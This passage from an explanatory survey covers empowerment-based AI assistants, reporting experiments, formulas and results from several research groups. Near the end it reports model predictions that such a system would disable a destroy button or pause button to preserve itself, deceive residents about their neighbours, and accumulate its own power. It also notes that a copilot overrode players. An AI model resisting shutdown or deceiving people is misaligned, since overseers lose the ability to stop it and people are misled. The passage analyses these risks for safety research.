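| Increases empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no new evidence and never corrected its mistake. The empowerment assistant was slower but didn't depend on guessing the goal. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring goals works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

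Twenty real people also played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, with two copilots. Both copilots earned rewards for landing at the site, although they could not see where it was. One also earned a bonus for keeping the lander in situations from which random steering would lead to widely varying positions, a rough substitute for empowerment. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with that copilot and 17% with the other.

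This is direct evidence that an assistant can help people by increasing their control, but the copilot was also rewarded for the task itself. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The player then had options but never got to use them, like the household that stays cold to save fuel. The player and the copilot also steered the same lander, so the bonus could not distinguish the player's control from the copilot's. Participants agreed that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the game easier, but they did not report significantly more control.

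Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. They proposed three simpler measures of how much choice another agent, the leader, has:

- The number of situations the leader can reach within a fixed number of steps.
- The entropy of the leader's position after those steps, which is high if it could be in many places with similar probability.
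- The entropy of the leader's next action.

They apply the argument about power-seeking to helping people. If keeping options open helps with most goals, then a helper that keeps a person's options open will probably help with whatever that person wants.

In one test, a helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader. In another, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few options inside, but one that looked further ahead did not. People often narrow their options for a while to get something they want, for example by having an operation, so a helper that doesn't look far enough ahead could harm them.

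In a foraging game that required two agents to collect each apple, a helper rewarded only for how much choice the leader had did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's amount of choice protected the leader better than helpers that shared the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the choice measure gave feedback at every step, while the shared reward mostly changed when a chaser caught the leader.

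Both games used the entropy of the leader's next action, which is highest when the leader acts at random. This did little harm here because the leader had finished learning before the helper arrived. But if tools for people were scored this way, a tool could score well by confusing its users so that they act more randomly.

### Other people's goals in the average

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, came closer to the usefulness score. Their program receives its ordinary reward and, when it finishes, an extra reward for the situation it leaves to others. Leaving out a discount for time, its total is

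α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final situation)

Each V is a value function, which gives the reward that some other agent can expect from a situation, and P(V) is its probability. The sum is the average value that other agents can attain, and those agents need not be perfect. The caring coefficients, α₁ and α₂, set how much the program's own reward and the others' rewards count. Without discounting, Krakovna and colleagues' method of rewarding a machine for its ability to do future tasks is a special case in which every value function belongs to the machine itself.

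In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with a single key. The second followed a fixed routine, and the first learned what to do with α₁ set to 1:

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent left with the key. Returning it lowered that agent's score by 1 point and saved the other agent 90 points. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the other use the key first, which only moved the delay from the other agent to itself.

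The rule for combining people's values also affected what the program did here. When the program had to leave a doll for several other agents to play with, it put the doll near most of them if it used the average, while under a worst-case rule it made the farthest agent's walk as short as possible. Under a rule that counted only losses, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one of them worse off. In another example, the program gave so much weight to one agent's garden that it built a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

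Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain a realistic distribution of value functions, beyond suggesting watching the environment, simulating it or asking many people. They also warn that different agents' rewards may be on different scales, and that a program might avoid a penalty for harming others by never finishing its task.

### Larger worlds and a link to rewards

Du and colleagues' method did not work well in larger worlds. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained networks to estimate how much a person's current action changes the probabilities of later situations. They call the result effective empowerment because it measures how much control people's actual behavior gives them, not the maximum they could have.

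In the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant moved ingredients and dishes for a program that imitated human players, as the study included no real people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 on average. They scored 69 when the assistant acted at random, 39 when it inferred the cook's reward and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. In two other kitchens, their assistant beat the best alternative by less, scoring 72 to 60 in one and 8.4 to 6.0 in the other.

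Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and the rewards people get:

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

The constant e is about 2.72, and β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions. The result holds over a long enough time horizon if the person can reach every situation and their possible reward functions are spread uniformly over all situations. It therefore connects empowerment to the average reward the person can attain when no goal is favored over others. It doesn't show that empowerment helps with the goals people tend to have, and it guarantees only a minimum, so more empowerment doesn't always mean a higher average reward.

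They give an example in which the two differ. Parents with a young child have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

### Assistants that write text

Coding assistants often write a large block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write the predictable part and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision.

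Their method cuts a human-written program at a random point. A language model estimates how likely each piece of the remaining text was. The method keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce that stretch. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.2. The first three have a combined probability of 0.90, and adding the fourth reduces it to 0.18, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

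In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often than those of a strong alternative, and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. On difficult problems, it raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

The training required no ratings and no inference about what the programmer wanted. It used predictability as a sign that a piece of text involved no important decision, rather than directly measuring what the programmer could do afterwards. Common mistakes are predictable too, so this method could train an assistant to complete them.

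Other researchers evaluate existing assistants. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer, and an assistant scores well if it gives useful background and lets the student do the rest. The paper connects this kind of learning with empowerment and with Turner and colleagues' definition of power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports large-scale evidence that ordinary use of AI assistants can disempower people, and warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may make this worse. This evidence strengthens the case against using approval as the standard of usefulness. It also suggests that a score should include what users can do without the assistant, since an assistant that solves every problem for a student can raise the student's marks without teaching the student anything.

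### A score built from people's goals

Heitzig and Potham designed a measure that takes people's mistakes into account, and combined it across people and over time. They calculate it in several steps, starting with one person's ability to achieve one goal, g:

C_g(s) = 1 if s is one of the goal's target situations, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C_g in the next situation

This is the discounted probability of success, with discount γ, that was used earlier to put all goals on one scale. The AI system has to predict what the person would do, what other people would do, averaged over their possible goals, and what it would do itself. In the lift with the wrong labels, this ability is zero for a passenger who keeps trusting the labels.

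The person's power, in bits, is then

I = log2 Σ C_g^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, which gives the sum of squares used earlier to compare the battery with the glucose monitor.

The requirement that ζ exceed 1 comes from an axiom called reliability preference, under which a person's power must rise if a change makes an easier goal more attainable and a harder goal less attainable by the same amount.

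Because of the axiom, the measure can rise even when people become less likely to achieve their one difficult and important goal. Suppose that, in the household with a diabetic member, the probability of achieving one everyday goal rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the probability of achieving the health goal falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The plain average doesn't change, but the sum of the squared probabilities rises from 2.29 to 2.37. By this measure the household has gained power, although its chance of keeping the patient well has halved.

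### Protecting the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham treat inequality between people in the opposite way. They combine the power of everyone affected with

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. If ξ is 1 and one person has 3 bits while another has none, the total is −0.17. Raising the first person to 10 bits brings the total to about 0. Giving the second person a single bit brings it to 0.68, which is higher than any increase for the first person could achieve.

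How far this protection extends depends on ξ. In the village that had to choose between two buses, one resident in ten used a wheelchair. The bus with steps would give the other nine a choice of three places and leave the wheelchair user with only the village, while the step-free bus would give everyone two places. If people always reach the place they choose and delay doesn't matter, each person's power is log2 of the number of places:

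| Value of ξ | Bus with steps | Step-free bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −2.32 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.32 |
| 3 | −0.42 | −0.32 |

A higher total is better, so the step-free bus is the better option only in the last row. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require some aversion to inequality, but someone still has to decide how much.

Counting everyone's power also helps distinguish medicine from poison. A poison gives its owner more control over someone else's health, but it can take away nearly all the victim's power, and the total includes that loss.

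The next step covers the future:

L = −log2 E[(Σ γ^t × 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]

P_t is the total at time t, γ gives less weight to later times, and E averages over possible futures. Higher values of η make periods of low power count more heavily, and higher values of ρ do the same for unlucky futures. A system using this measure should therefore prefer giving people steady, predictable power to taking a gamble that might leave them with very little.

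Finally, the AI system chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their scores, instead of always taking the best one:

probability of action a ∝ 2^(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that the system expects after taking action a. If one action scores one bit higher than another, the system is twice as likely to choose it when β is 1 and 32 times as likely when β is 5. Heitzig and Potham recommend this soft maximisation because the system's model of the world will contain errors and the measure will miss some aspects of power. An extremely high score may result from one of these errors or omissions. The drawback is that the system sometimes takes an action it expects to be worse.

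### How such a system might behave

Heitzig and Potham worked out the system's likely behaviour in small mathematical models, not in tests with people. Some of the results are encouraging. If people choose imperfectly, the best number of options to offer is about

(r − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where r is how many times likelier a person is to pick the option they want than any particular other one. In the earlier menu example, this gives the nine options at which the person's power peaked. A system that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

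The system would also ask people to confirm their orders. Suppose a person presses the wrong one of two buttons 10% of the time, each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, and failing to confirm an order sends the person back to the start. The system would then ask for one confirmation, because that gives the person an ability to get what they want of 0.964, compared with 0.891 if it obeys at once and 0.958 if it asks for two confirmations.

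Binding promises would also help, because people can plan better when they know what a machine will do. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) strengthened the AI system's incentive to make such promises by having it assume that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. They chose this assumption for that effect rather than because it is realistic.

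Other predictions of Heitzig and Potham's model are more worrying. Suppose a person has one button that pauses the AI system and another that destroys it. For most settings of the model, the system disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if it predicts frequent pauses or estimates that people depend on it heavily. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system then keeps the pause button only if it predicts that the person will press it less than about one time in eleven, unless it estimates that the person is very unlikely to destroy the system.

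Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this resistance is undesirable, since the system resists only when doing so increases human power by its own measure. But a system that overestimates its usefulness has the strongest reason to resist, and it is also the one people most need to be able to stop. Giving the off-switch strict priority over the system's other work, as Nayebi proposes, would address this problem directly.

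The system might also deceive people about one another. Suppose residents would save water in a drought only if they believed their neighbours were doing so. If nobody is saving water, the system could raise everyone's power by telling each resident that the others are. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between what people believe about others and what the system predicts.

The system might also gain power of its own. If it does research and shares the results, some may be useful only to the system because people can't understand them. And if people come to rely on the system, they may be helpless when it fails. To discourage this dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan for a small chance that it will stop working or even start trying to reduce people's power.

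### People the assistant is not helping

An assistant that makes one person more powerful can make somebody else less so. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured this in small simulated rooms. Each contained a user, a bystander and boxes that could block their way. The assistant served only the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each row of this table:

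| What the assistant could do | Disempowerment when increasing the user's empowerment | Disempowerment when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two methods was statistically significant in the last two rows but not in the first two, where the assistant had a body that took up space. The definition includes any loss, however small, so at a rate of 56% the bystander did at least as well in the other 44% of layouts. The 96% rate is much harder to dismiss because it leaves only 4% of layouts without a loss.

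An assistant with a body sometimes stood on the bystander's goal or in a narrow gap. One without a body sometimes left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them would not have helped the user. The assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone.

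Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective. In 106 layouts where an empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

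### What the methods must know about people

None of the empowerment or choice methods has to infer what a person currently wants, but all of them need some information about people:

| Method | Information about people |
|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The actions a person can take and their effects |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Where the person tends to go, or how likely each next action is |
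| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | A distribution over what others value and how well they can achieve it |
| Myers and colleagues | The actions people take and what happens afterwards |
| Ellis and colleagues on coding assistants | Text that people have written, and a model that predicts it |
| Heitzig and Potham | Possible goals, and how people would behave if they had each one |

Heitzig and Potham's method needs the most detailed model of behaviour. Their 2025 version models a person who acts partly from habit and partly from imperfect planning, follows social norms, and may have wrong beliefs about other people. The model also has to represent limits on attention and reasoning. Without these details, the system couldn't calculate how many options are too many or when to ask for confirmation.

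The system also needs a definition of who counts as a person. Every additional person makes the sum inside P larger and the total smaller. Two people with 1 bit each give a total of 0, and leaving one out raises it to 1. A system that could decide whom to count would therefore have an incentive to exclude people, and one that could influence the size of the population might have an incentive to keep it small. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human will cause problems in very large settings.

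The reasons for avoiding human models apply more strongly to some of these methods than to others. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted reviewers' approval to be independent evidence that a design is good. Approval remains largely independent when the solver is a simple description of people's physical abilities, because a record of which steps a resident can climb contains almost no information about how reviewers judge. It is much less independent when the system models people's mistakes and false beliefs, since the system could use that model to mislead a reviewer. Heitzig and Potham's own prediction about manipulated beliefs shows that this concern is realistic.

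When people are the solvers, accidentally reversing the objective's sign would make the system optimize for leaving people helpless. Myers and colleagues note that the sign of their objective is trivial to change, and that someone could do it deliberately to weaken political opponents.

A designer can limit these risks by choosing the simplest solver that the task allows. Timetables, walking speeds and who needs step-free access may be enough to compare bus lines, but comparing manuals or medical devices requires a more detailed model that predicts what people will misunderstand. The designer could keep this model in a separate program, as with a language model that supplies goals, though a design system that could get enough scores from it might infer much of what it contains.

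### Learning which goals matter

Heitzig and Potham mention the option of updating the goal distribution as the system observes somebody's actions, which is a compromise between sampling goals and inferring them. Suppose a resident is equally likely to be going to a clinic, a shop or a college. The system observes them taking a path that 80% of people going to the clinic would take, but that 10% of people going to the shop and 10% of people going to the college would take. The probability that they are going to the clinic rises from 33% to 80%, and the probabilities for the shop and the college each fall to 10%.

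If the resident is really going to the shop, the system still has some incentive to keep the way there clear. An assistant that had concluded the resident was going to the clinic would have no such incentive, and could block the way to the shop, like the assistants in Du and colleagues' experiment that put a block on the person's goal. Updating could therefore combine some of the speed of goal inference with some of the safety of empowerment.

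The designer can set how quickly the system learns and forgets. If it learns slowly and soon returns to the general distribution, it behaves much like a system that only empowers people. If it learns quickly and forgets nothing, it becomes an ordinary personal assistant with a detailed model of its user.
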